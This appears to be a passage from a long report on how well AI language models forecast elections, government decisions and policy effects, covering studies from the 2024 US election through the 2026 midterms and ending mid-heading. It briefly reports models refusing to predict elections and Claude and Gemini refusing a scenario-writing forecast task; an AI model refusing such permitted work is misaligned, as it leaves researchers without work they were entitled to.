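Both models did best on geopolitics, with or without news. Politics, which here includes elections, parties and domestic policy, came second, except that Claude with news did better on sports. Questions about dramatic international events usually resolve "no", so the good scores on geopolitics do not necessarily mean that the models understand diplomacy better than sport. Karkar and Chopra do not report how often each subject's questions resolved "yes", so readers cannot compare the scores with the base rate. With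 25 questions per subject, the margin of error on each score is roughly 0.1, about as large as the differences between subjects.

GPT-4.1's scores in the same study cannot be right. It answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. A model with 88% accuracy cannot score worse than 0.34 if its probabilities are on the same side of 50% as its answers. The models had to give a yes-or-no answer and a confidence figure, which Karkar and Chopra treated as the probability of "yes". GPT-4.1 probably gave its confidence in its answer instead, so a confident "no" was counted as a confident "yes". The other models' scores may contain some of the same error.

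The written answers help explain why news sometimes made political forecasts worse. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model answered no with a confidence of 0.85, citing precedent and the difficulty of implementing such a policy. After reading headlines from April and May that described an increase as likely, it answered yes with a confidence of 0.65, but the increase did not happen. The model had treated talk about a policy as if it were the policy itself, much as Claude Opus 4.6 took the Nigerian union president's threat of a strike at face value.

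AI models are also weak at forecasts that combine events, which are important for policy. The original ForecastBench test also asked models for probabilities about pairs of events, such as the probability that both would happen or only one would. On a set that included these pairs, the best model scored 0.130 and the superforecasters scored 0.076, even though Karger and colleagues had calculated the superforecasters' answers for the pairs by assuming that the events were unrelated. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. The experts he interviewed expected gradual improvement but thought that AI still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional forecasts.

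Some forecasters have changed their minds about AI and politics because of the Metaculus Cup, an open competition in which people and bots answer the same questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew a judgment made a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. Preseen, an AI forecasting company that de Neufville works with, had come third in the spring, and on 20 August a bot was leading the summer competition. But each cup has only about fifty questions, and not all of them are political. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that one was who would win Nepal's election, but a forecaster's rank also depends on the questions about other subjects. Rank depends on how many questions someone answers, too. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot based on Claude Sonnet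 4.5 came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring, and also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

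## Tests during real elections

Live tournaments contain too few political questions to show how well models forecast elections. Other researchers have tested models on one election at a time and recorded the models' answers before officials counted the votes.

### Indirect forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Eight of the models had no web access. When asked who would win, many models refused to answer, presumably because their developers had trained them to avoid election predictions.

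Cen and colleagues therefore inferred a forecast from other answers. They asked each model to predict how voters would answer typical exit-poll questions, first for all voters and then separately for those who would vote for Kamala Harris, Donald Trump and Joe Biden. (Biden had just left the race, but the researchers kept the questions about him.) With only Harris and Trump, the figure for all voters should be a weighted average of the figures for the two camps. If $b$ is Trump's share of the vote,

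$$x_{\text{all}} = b\,x_{\text{Trump}} + (1-b)\,x_{\text{Harris}}, \qquad b = \frac{x_{\text{all}} - x_{\text{Harris}}}{x_{\text{Trump}} - x_{\text{Harris}}} .$$

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of Trump's voters, 20% of Harris's voters and 42% of all voters will call crime an important factor. Then $b$ is 22/40, so these predictions imply that Trump gets 55% of the vote.

The winner implied by GPT-4o's answers depended on the question. Its answers about education, immigration and climate change implied that Harris's voters were more typical of the electorate, while its answers about how well the federal government was working and about voters' opinions of Harris implied that Trump's were. On some questions, its answers fit no possible split of the vote. For example, the share of voters it predicted would say that life would be better for the next generation was lower for the whole electorate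 than for the supporters of any of the three candidates, which is impossible if everyone votes for one of them. Cen and colleagues conclude that models may not be coherent enough for forecasting.

Some of this inconsistency may come from the method. If a model's estimates for the two camps differ by only five points on a question, an error of one point in its estimate for all voters shifts the implied vote share by 20 points. A lead for Trump on some of the questions is therefore not evidence that GPT-4o predicted his victory.

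The answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the campaign. Models without web access varied from day to day even with randomness switched off. On 3 September several Claude and GPT models changed their answers abruptly, and the researchers could not find the cause. A shift in GPT-4o's answers in early October coincided with an update from OpenAI. A tester may therefore get a different forecast from the same product a week later. Some models also lacked basic facts. In September, a month after Harris's nomination, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still answered that the nominees were not confirmed.

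Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, used the same data to check the models' estimates of the share of voters with a favourable opinion of each candidate, an easier question than the election result. They compared estimates from nine versions of the models with five national polls from late July to late October. On average over the period, all nine overestimated Harris's favourability. Their median estimate was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave estimates above 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Versions with web search were not consistently more accurate, although they could have looked up the polls.

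The comparison is a little uneven because the models had to predict the answers of people who voted, while the benchmarks were surveys of all adults, registered voters or likely voters. Parikh and colleagues call these surveys exit polls, but they were taken before the election. This mismatch can't account for errors of 30 points. The models' answers also varied a lot around the averages. In an answer of 23 September quoted in the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated that 42% of voters viewed Harris favourably and 51% unfavourably, which is worse for her than the near-even ratings in the polls. The results cover only models that gave usable answers. Claude 3 Haiku would estimate Trump's rating but not Harris's.

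### Simulated voters in the European Parliament election

Researchers can use a model to simulate individual votes instead of asking it for the election result. They take profiles of people from a survey or census, write each one into a prompt, and ask the model which party that person would choose. They then weight the answers so that the mix of people matches the population, and add them up to get a simulated election. This costs far less than interviewing people, and it seemed to work when Argyle and colleagues tried it in 2023 on respondents to US election surveys from 2012 to 2020. The simulated votes matched the real ones about 90% of the time. But the 2012 and 2016 elections were over when the model was trained, so its training text could describe who had voted for whom.

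Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2024), in *United in Diversity?*, tried the method on the European Parliament election of June 2024 before it took place. They based their profiles on 26,047 eligible voters in all 27 member states who had answered an EU survey a year earlier. Each prompt gave the country and its main parties, followed by the person's age, gender, education, class, occupation and type of neighbourhood. It then described the person's interest in politics, left-right position, trust in the EU, and view on whether the EU should decide more. The model had to reply with the name of a party, or "No" for not voting. A notice LMU Munich published three days after the election, *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024), confirms that the researchers had collected GPT's answers before the vote.

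| Measure | Result for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|
| Average turnout | 83% predicted, 49% actual |
| Countries with the right winning party | 11 of 27 |
| Parties placed in the right rank, average across countries | 8% |
| Average error in a party's vote share | 7 to 15 points, depending on the country |

The simulated voters did better in western countries with widely spoken languages, and worst in eastern European countries with Slavic languages. In Germany they underestimated support for the far right. Von der Heyde and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, which contains much more text in some languages than in others and mainly reflects people who write online. Translating the prompts from English made the predicted vote shares less accurate in German and Swedish, and only slightly more accurate in French and Polish. The errors therefore probably come more from how little the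 model has learned about a country's politics than from the language of the prompt.

The profiles also suited some countries better than others, because every prompt used the same dozen or so characteristics and what divides voters differs by country. A Belgian's native language or a Pole's church attendance may predict their vote better than their trust in the EU, but the prompts left out both language and church attendance. Von der Heyde and colleagues suggest adding characteristics that matter in each country and allowing for electoral thresholds, tactical voting and the number of parties. Compulsory voting made no difference to the turnout the model predicted, even though the model could have learned which countries have it.

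Another likely cause is that the model gives only the most probable answer for each voter. A model that does this could be right about every individual probability and still be badly wrong about the election. If 60% of 1,000 people with the same profile will vote, the best single guess for each of them is that they will vote, so the model predicts a turnout of 100%. Similarly, a small party that attracts 8% of every type of voter is never anyone's most probable choice, so the model predicts that it will get no votes.

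With the political attitudes removed from the prompts, the predictions got worse. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to replace surveys, because the attitudes came from a survey. The newer the profiles have to be, the less the method saves. Llama 3.1, from Meta, overestimated turnout even more than GPT-4 Turbo and had similar trouble with eastern Europe, so the failure was not peculiar to one company's model. (Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so that part of the study was a backtest.)

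### 42,265 voters in Makerfield

Makerfield, near Manchester, held a by-election in June 2026. Andy Burnham, the Labour mayor of Greater Manchester, needed the seat to challenge Keir Starmer for the party leadership and the office of prime minister. On polling day, *Simulating the Makerfield by-election with LLMs* (2026) had four inexpensive models each play 42,265 local voters. The voters' profiles gave age, gender, ethnicity and a rough measure of household deprivation, in proportions that matched official statistics. Each simulated voter also got a page about the election, with national polls and recent local results, and a list of the 14 candidates in random order. The simulated result was published after the polls closed and before the real result came out.

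| Forecast | Winner |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.4-mini | Burnham, Labour |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | Robert Kenyon, Reform UK |
| Grok 4.3 | Robert Kenyon, with the Greens second |
| Gemini 3.1-flash-lite | Robert Kenyon, with the Greens second |
| Polymarket, on the afternoon of the vote | Burnham, 94% |
| Metaculus, the day before | Burnham, 88.3% |

Burnham won by about 9,000 votes, close to the margin GPT 5.4-mini had predicted. But with four models and two plausible winners, it is not surprising that one model did well. The only reason to pick GPT 5.4-mini in advance was that its answer agreed with the markets. According to the paper, the experiment is more informative about differences between models than about election forecasting.

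The large number of simulated voters did not help. A random sample of 42,265 real people would have had a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but the simulated voters all depended on one model's estimates of how, for example, a 60-year-old white man in a poor household votes. If those estimates are wrong, adding more voters repeats the error. The profiles also did not include past votes. Three of the models apparently relied on Reform's strength in the national polls and gave too little weight to an unusually prominent local candidate.

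None of the models predicted that Restore Britain would come third. The party was founded in February 2026, probably too late to be in the models' training data, and it barely featured in the simulations even though its candidate was on the list.

### Trading on the Texas primaries

Free Systems' *An agentic experiment in Texas* describes how the political scientists Hall and Dan Thompson bet on the two Texas Senate primaries in March 2026 while the votes were being counted, and ran a team of autonomous AI agents on the same markets.

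The US prediction market Kalshi showed clearer favorites than the polls in both primaries. It put Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 82%, while the polling average had him only 2.3 points ahead of Senator John Cornyn, with neither near the 50% needed to avoid a runoff. For the Democratic nomination, Kalshi put James Talarico's chance at 75% against Jasmine Crockett, while the polls were nearly tied.

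Hall and Thompson already had a statistical model of the kind that news organisations use to call elections. It takes the counties that have reported most of their votes, compares their results with their past results and demographics, and uses the pattern to estimate the votes still to come. They had mixed results with a similar model in the New York and New Jersey elections in November 2025 because they had to do much of the work by hand and prices moved before they had finished. For Texas, they had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, build a live dashboard around the model, which took an hour or two. Just before the polls closed, they had it convert the estimates into the exact ranges on which Kalshi's contracts paid out, such as a win by zero to three points.

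The first returns had Cornyn ahead by 8.6 points. Traders apparently expected the lead to disappear, and a contract that would pay a dollar if Cornyn won by up to three points cost 20 cents. The model predicted a narrow Cornyn win, so the two bought it. Over the next two hours, votes from Montgomery County, Paxton's stronghold, reduced the lead to 2.6 points. They kept the contract because the dashboard showed that many uncounted votes were in places that favoured Cornyn. By 10 p.m. it was trading above 85 cents, and Cornyn finished about 1.2 points ahead. In the Democratic race, the model correctly predicted that Talarico would win by six to nine points. The two made a 24% return on all their bets and 56% on those about margins.

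The agents worked without human involvement: several researched each question separately, a supervising agent reconciled their estimates, and a final step corrected for language models' tendency to give estimates too close to 50%. Hall and Thompson had adapted this design from a system that does about as well as superforecasters on standard tests. On election night, the agents were still deliberating when prices moved. Some of their ideas also made little political sense. One agent argued that the Democratic nomination in Texas was a reason to bet on Trump's impeachment, and the agents speculated that a Paxton win would lengthen a government shutdown by encouraging Trump's supporters.

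Free Systems treats this as a victory for experts with AI tools over AI alone. But the experts had a proprietary statistical model and a dashboard, and there is no sign that the agents had either, so the trial does not separate the value of expertise from the value of the statistical model. Free Systems also gives no figure for the agents' returns. On the winning side, Claude wrote software and made no forecast, so the win is little evidence of how well it understands Texas politics.

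The market may also have been less wrong than it looked. Paxton's 82% was the price of a bet that he would win the nomination, which a runoff would decide, so his second place in the first round did not settle it. The margin contracts are better evidence, but they are only a few bets on two races in one state on one night. One of the firms Hall advises, a16z crypto, is an investor in Kalshi.

### The 2026 midterms: the result and the forecasts to beat

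The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the largest test so far. Democrats won the House with between 255 and 260 of the 435 seats. They also gained nine Senate seats, giving them a majority of 56 to 44, as Stevenson (2026) reports in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*.

Any AI forecast has to compete with betting markets and with statistical models, which combine polls with past results and economic data. The table gives each forecaster's final probability of Democratic control and Brier score, from Morris (2026), *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*.

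| Forecaster | House | Brier score | Senate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (model) | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket (market) | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi (market) | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

*The Economist*'s model gave the Democrats about an even chance of winning the Senate. Scott (2026), in *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms*, summarises political scientists' forecasts from a special issue of the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics*, which used methods ranging from economic models to simulated voters. All 12 forecasts for the House had the Democrats winning, but most of the forecasters expected the Republicans to win the Senate narrowly.

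Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, so in this table a forecaster is grading its own work, though the scores follow directly from the published probabilities. Morris (2026) reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* that an analysis by the *New York Times* also ranked FiftyPlusOne first over the whole campaign. However, the markets were better on individual races in the last days before the vote. Williams (2026) likewise found in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that markets picked the winners of several key races better than the late polls did. The market price is therefore the harder baseline to beat for an AI system that forecasts on election eve.

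### Simulated voters in 14 Senate races

The most systematic AI forecast of the midterms is in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026). Verasight sells surveys of real people, and Morris wrote the report with two co-authors. They finalized their forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the vote.

For each state, they drew 1,000 profiles from a population table with 21 million combinations of characteristics. They had adjusted the table to match the 2024 election result and current figures on how many Americans identify with each party. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated each profile's probability of voting for each candidate. Adding up these probabilities gives Democrats 60% of the votes from a group that is 60% likely to vote Democratic, whereas using the model's best guess for each profile would give them all of that group's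 votes.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The simulated voters did worse on every line, but not by much. One more correct winner in 14 means nothing by itself. It helps to split the typical error into the lean that all the races had in common and the rest:

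$$\text{total error}^2 = \text{common lean}^2 + \text{remaining error}^2$$

The remaining error is $\sqrt{8.3^2 - 5.7^2}$, or 6.0 points, for the simulated voters and 5.1 points for the polls. About two thirds of the difference in squared error between the methods therefore came from the common lean. GPT-6 Sol was not much worse than the polls at estimating which states were better or worse for the Democrats than the rest. It mainly misjudged how far the whole country had moved. One possible reason is that the researchers had matched the profiles to the 2024 electorate, which chose Trump, and a model without current polls has little information about how much has changed since.

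Errors among particular groups fit this explanation. Verasight compared the simulated voters with CNN's survey of voters and found the largest errors among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Party loyalty and past behaviour are least useful for predicting how these groups vote. The simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups right but underestimated their size.

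*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study (Smith, 2026), found the opposite fault. Simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal. The two findings may be compatible, because taking a single best answer from each profile pushes groups toward 0% or 100%, while averaging cautious probabilities pulls the groups together. A researcher could get either result from the same model by changing whether it gives single answers or probabilities.

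A better model and longer profiles did not reliably improve accuracy in an earlier comparison with 1,500 real adults. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns used GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and added voting records and a question about attitudes to the profiles. The simulations came close on the most common poll questions but failed on most new ones. Elections should be among the easiest cases for the method because people write so much about how different groups vote.

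### Ten chatbots with and without the polls

Two weeks before the midterms, David Wheeler, who runs a forecasting site, asked ten chatbots which party would win each chamber (*I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, 2026). The chatbots, which included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, were told to consult the polls, the betting markets and Wheeler's own model first. All ten answered that the Democrats would win both.

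Wheeler then repeated the questions and told the models to use no polls, markets or forecasts. All ten still predicted that the Democrats would win the House, with chances from 68% to 92%. Six switched their Senate prediction to the Republicans, with chances from 55% to 65%. Their reasoning was that the Democrats needed a net gain of four seats and that most of the Republican seats at stake were in conservative states.

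With the polls, the chatbots had put the Democrats' chances in the Senate at 62–65%, which gives a Brier score of 0.12 to 0.14. Without the polls, the six that switched would score between 0.30 and 0.42, worse than always saying 50%. The ten matching answers in the first round were not independent, because the chatbots had read the same few sites. As in the live tournaments, the models may have largely copied their answers.

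This is an anecdote, with one trial per chatbot and no published protocol. The second round was also not properly blind, because Perplexity searches the web by default and had access to current figures, and telling a model to ignore what it has read is unreliable. Like the six chatbots, most of the political scientists in the journal's special issue expected the Republicans to keep the Senate. Some of the chatbots' errors were more basic. Meta's chatbot argued from the list of seats contested in 2024, and another predicted that the Democrats would gain the governorship of Maine, which they already held. Hall's trading agent had made a similar mistake when it assumed the elections were over, and its favourite bet, that the Republicans would win both houses, lost.

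Chatbots that do look up polls depend on the polls being genuine. On 20 October a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. Its figures had already appeared in several well-known polling averages. Innovating for the Public Good had been checking how seven AI and search products answered common voter questions about 63 competitive races. Its report, *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), found the firm's polls in answers about 15 of those races. Once someone exposes a bad poll, a forecaster who averages many polls can remove it, but a chatbot's user would have to notice the firm's name among the sources.

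### Why 35 races count as about three

The 35 Senate races of November 2026 provided fewer than 35 independent tests, because the polls erred in the same direction almost everywhere. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) compares the final surveys of five pollsters in six toss-up Senate races, all of which the Democrats won. The pollsters' average errors ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, and every miss of more than five points understated the Democrats. The article also reports that the polling averages had the wrong candidate ahead in South Carolina's Senate race and the Texas governor's race.

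National polls had the same fault. They put the Democrats about 9 points ahead in the vote for the House, but the actual lead was about 14. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, attributes most of the error to how pollsters decided which respondents would vote. A wrong assumption about who will vote affects every state at once. It also affects forecasts, because statistical models and markets both draw directly or indirectly on the polls, as Fisher (2026) points out in *US midterms 2026*.

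A standard formula shows how much information this costs. Suppose a forecaster's errors in $n$ races all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr] .$$

With independent races it would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the correlated races are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

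independent ones. For 35 races and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 34 × 0.3, or 11.2, and 35 divided by 11.2 is about 3.1. Adding races hardly helps. All 435 House districts would be worth 3.3 at the same correlation, and no number of races could be worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.33.

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. At 0.1, the 35 races would be equivalent to eight independent ones, and at 0.5 to fewer than two. Verasight's figures suggest that 0.3 is not too high. In its 14 races, the common lean made up about 35% of the polls' squared error and 47% of the simulated voters'. Those shares are a crude guide to the correlation, because a single election gives only one example of a common lean.

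Comparing two forecasters on the same races removes errors that both make, but one can still beat the other almost everywhere without understanding voters better. If one of two otherwise identical models added three points to the Democrats in every state, it would have looked better almost everywhere in 2026 and worse almost everywhere in 2016 and 2020, when the polls understated Trump's support.

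Some published comparisons have this weakness. Morris reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecast of who would control each chamber beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from 1 August to election day. FiftyPlusOne was more confident than Kalshi throughout that the Democrats would win each chamber, and they won both. The results for all 95 days therefore depend on two outcomes, which came from the same national swing. If the Republicans had kept the Senate, FiftyPlusOne's Senate forecast would have lost to Kalshi's on all 95 days.

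If each congressional election provides the equivalent of about three independent races, collecting the equivalent of 30 would take about ten elections, or twenty years. Developers replace their models within months, so no single model will have a record that long on American elections. Votes in different countries share fewer causes of error, so they would provide more information than the same number of Senate races on one night.

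## Tests on government decisions and the effects of policies

Elections are rare, but parliaments, courts and central banks make and publish decisions all year round. Predicting a decision and predicting its effects are different skills, and a model may be good at one but not the other. For example, it could correctly predict which deputies will vote for a rent freeze but be quite wrong about how the freeze will affect rents.

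### Votes in the UN Security Council

*Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns UN Security Council records from 1994 to 2024 into a test called UNBench. In one task, the model plays the country that wrote a draft resolution and picks a co-sponsor from a list. In others, it votes as a Council member, predicts whether the Council will adopt the draft, or writes a speech explaining a country's vote. Software scores the speeches by their similarity to the real ones, which measures style at least as much as judgment. The table gives GPT-4o's results on the other tasks.

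| Task | GPT-4o | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsor, from two candidates | 72.6% | 50% (guessing) |
| Co-sponsor, from five candidates | 46.4% | 20% (guessing) |
| A country's vote, balanced accuracy | 67.7% | 33.3% (always "in favour") |
| Adoption of a draft, balanced accuracy | 82.3% | 50% (always "adopted") |

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers in each category, averaged over the categories. Plain accuracy would be misleading because 17,020 of the 17,430 votes were in favour, so a program that always predicted a vote in favour would be right about 98% of the time. GPT-4o got 92.2% of the votes in the test right, which is worse than always predicting a vote in favour. Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, had a slightly higher balanced accuracy on votes than GPT-4o (69.9%). GPT-4o was more useful for predicting whether drafts would be adopted. It identified about two thirds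 of the drafts that failed, and 71% of the drafts it predicted would fail did fail.

Almost all of this material was public long before GPT-4o's training. The UN publishes the drafts, votes and transcripts, and newspapers report the contested votes. Liang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4o's results before and after its stated training cutoff of October 2023. On countries' votes, balanced accuracy fell from 67.5% to 52.8%, as expected if memory had been helping. But the fall could also be an artifact of balanced accuracy, because the whole dataset contains only 16 votes against a draft. If two of them came after the cutoff, each would shift the later score by about 17 percentage points, more than the entire fall.

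On the adoption task, balanced accuracy was 81.6% before the cutoff and 82.8% after it. Liang and colleagues conclude that this task is less sensitive to time, but their figures can't support that conclusion. GPT-4o's accuracy, precision and recall imply a test set of about 1,000 drafts, and the separate results for the two periods imply that about 580 of these were counted as later than October 2023. The dataset averages 64 drafts a year, so only about 80 could have come from the last 15 months. Either the split for this task used a different date or one of the figures is wrong.

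GPT-4o's answer about the Biden–Xi meeting already cast doubt on that cutoff. *AI forecasting bots incoming* quotes the researcher Danny Halawi, who rejects it because the model also has information about Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the US House at the end of October 2023. When Liang and colleagues added dates to the prompt, balanced accuracy on adoption rose from 82.3% to 88.8%. The gain could be a sign of memory, since a date would help the model recall a particular vote, but the date also provides context about the wars and governments of the time.

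The UN General Assembly has many newer votes, which would make a cleaner test. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a UN file with 5,620 adopted resolutions and their recorded votes up to the session that opened in 2025. Members disagreed on all but 65 of them, so always predicting "yes" would work less well than in the Security Council. The study asks models for their opinions, in the form of how they would vote themselves, but a tester could use the same kind of record to test predictions. A model with a cutoff of June 2026 could be tested on the votes of autumn 2026. The Assembly takes up many of the same resolutions every year, so the baseline should be each country's vote on the previous version.

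### Interest rates, laws and court rulings

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared an AI forecasting system with the markets and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, using a backtest starting in November 2024 with controls to keep the AI from using later knowledge. Good Judgment reports that the AI did as well as the market but no better. Harford (2026), a columnist at the newspaper, gives the same result in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

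The AI apparently matched the market largely by consulting it. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, the AI wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it named two such sources, Polymarket and a tool that converts futures prices into probabilities. The *Financial Times* concluded that the AI could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

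Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters did better than both the market and the AI. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast dipped below 90%. The Federal Reserve cut rates, but the difference in Brier scores is tiny. A forecast of 92% scores 0.0064 and a forecast of 88% scores 0.0144, against zero for the superforecasters. Forecasting 100% is also risky. Compared with a steady 92%, one wrong forecast of 100% would cancel the gain from 24 correct ones, or three years of scheduled meetings.

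Only about 14 scheduled meetings took place between November 2024 and the test, and most rate decisions are widely expected. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) describes a study in which Kalshi's market was right about every decision and the other forecasters missed only one, in September 2024. A tie between the AI and the market over so few informative meetings is weak evidence that they forecast equally well. The superforecasters have a somewhat longer record. An earlier *Financial Times* analysis, summarised in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, found them 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment sells these forecasts, but the newspaper scored them.

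Some economists simulate the committee's debate instead of asking a model for a probability. George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* (2026) describes a simulation of the July 2025 meeting that the economist Tara Sinclair co-created, and calls its results remarkably accurate. However, one meeting provides only one outcome, which a simulation could reproduce for the wrong reasons.

For laws and court rulings, the evidence comes mainly from broader sets of questions, such as BTF-2, which includes questions on regulation and court cases. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, is running a live comparison. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts forecasts by three AI systems, from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, next to those of experts and Metaculus users. The experts' forecasts cover only six events, and the groups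 did not all forecast on the same day. The Metaculus figures date from 11 August, so its users may have seen news that the AI systems had not. A fair score would have to use forecasts from the same date.

### The path a government did not take

As in the earlier example of the minimum wage, a policy's effect is the difference between two outcomes, only one of which ever happens, so better data cannot supply the other. An experiment before the 2024 US presidential election shows how this affects scoring. Ghenis (2024), in *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, asked three models for economic and social statistics for 2025 under Kamala Harris and under Donald Trump. The models had to write a scene rather than forecast directly. In each scene, set in January 2026 in a world where the named candidate had won, a Federal Reserve economist analyses the past year's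 data and ends with the number. Ghenis, who runs a nonprofit that makes software for simulating economic policies, used this format because earlier work had found that stories improve forecasts. Each model wrote 500 scenes per statistic. Claude and Gemini refused to take part.

| Advantage for Harris in 2025 | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in fine-particle air pollution (micrograms per cubic metre) | 1.26 | 1.51 |
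| Fall in the poverty rate (percentage points) | 1.76 | 3.42 |
| Rise in real GDP per person (2017 dollars) | 388 | 802 |

GPT-4o-mini's answers pointed in the same direction. Trump won, so anyone can compare the Trump forecasts with the published figures for 2025. No one can ever check the Harris forecasts or the differences in the table, which are the part a voter would care about. Suppose a model had predicted GDP per person of 69,000 dollars under Trump and 69,388 under Harris, and the official figure was exactly 69,000. The Trump forecast would be perfect, but the model would have scored just as well with any other number for Harris.

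Repeating the question 500 times doesn't help with this, because it only averages out the random variation between scenes to give a precise measure of what the model tends to write. The agreement between models is also weak evidence, because they learned from much the same text and two of the three came from OpenAI. If that text contains more favourable predictions about Democratic presidents, all three would lean the same way. Ghenis knew of no backtest of forecasts that depend on who wins an election.

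### Accurate forecasts that mislead about a policy

A tester could collect conditional forecasts on many policies and score each one whose condition came true. Some governments would adopt a given policy and others would not, so over many cases the tester could score both forecasts that assume adoption and forecasts that assume no adoption. But a model can do well on such a test and still mislead a government about what the policy does.

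A hypothetical policy has no effect on the risk of recession. The economy is weak half the time. A recession follows with probability 0.5 when the economy is weak and 0.1 when it is strong. Governments adopt the policy with probability 0.8 when the economy is weak and 0.2 when it is strong. We would expect these numbers in 1,000 cases.

| Economy | Policy | Cases | Recessions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
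| Weak | adopted | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Weak | not adopted | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Strong | adopted | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Strong | not adopted | 400 | 40 | 10% |

Of the 500 cases with the policy, 210 (42%) end in recession, compared with 90 (18%) of the 500 without it. So the correct answer to "How likely is a recession if the government adopts the policy?" is 42%, and the correct answer if it does not is 18%. The policy is only a sign that the economy was already weak, but someone who read the two forecasts together would conclude that it raises the risk of recession by 24 points.

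This pair of forecasts has an expected Brier score of about 0.196, the average of 0.42 × 0.58 and 0.18 × 0.82. A forecaster who understood that the policy does nothing, and so gave the overall risk of 30% in both cases, would have an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, which is worse. Training a model on such scores would therefore push it toward the misleading forecasts.

A better question would specify the state of the economy before the decision. The right forecast is then 50% in a weak economy and 10% in a strong one, with or without the policy. These forecasts correctly imply that the policy has no effect, and they also have the best expected score, 0.17. But real governments react to many conditions. They may have unpublished figures or be about to lose an election, and any condition left out of the question can distort the comparison in the same way.

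In Alexander's political version of this, someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes simply because a bad economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and then last into 2027. The Harris and Trump scenes have a similar weakness. The GDP prompt gave data only up to 2023, so a model could have taken a Harris victory as a sign that the economy had done well in 2024.

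Several companies already offer conditional forecasts from AI systems. The forecasting experts Alexander interviewed suggested building causal forecasts from many conditional ones, by listing the relevant circumstances and, for each combination of them, comparing forecasts that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many for people to work through but manageable for a model. At least one company does something like this, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method also depends on the model's probabilities for combinations that may never have occurred, and on someone having chosen the right ten circumstances.

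The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in the computer strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can observe what happens with and without a given decision. A researcher can save a game, change one decision, and play both versions from the same point as many times as necessary. The difference between the two sets of games is the effect of the decision, which the researcher can compare with the model's forecast. The game can show whether a model wrongly treats building walls as a cause of attacks because players who build them are usually under attack. A model that passes might still make this kind of mistake about real governments, because nobody has written down the rules by which they work.

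### Predicting experiments before publication

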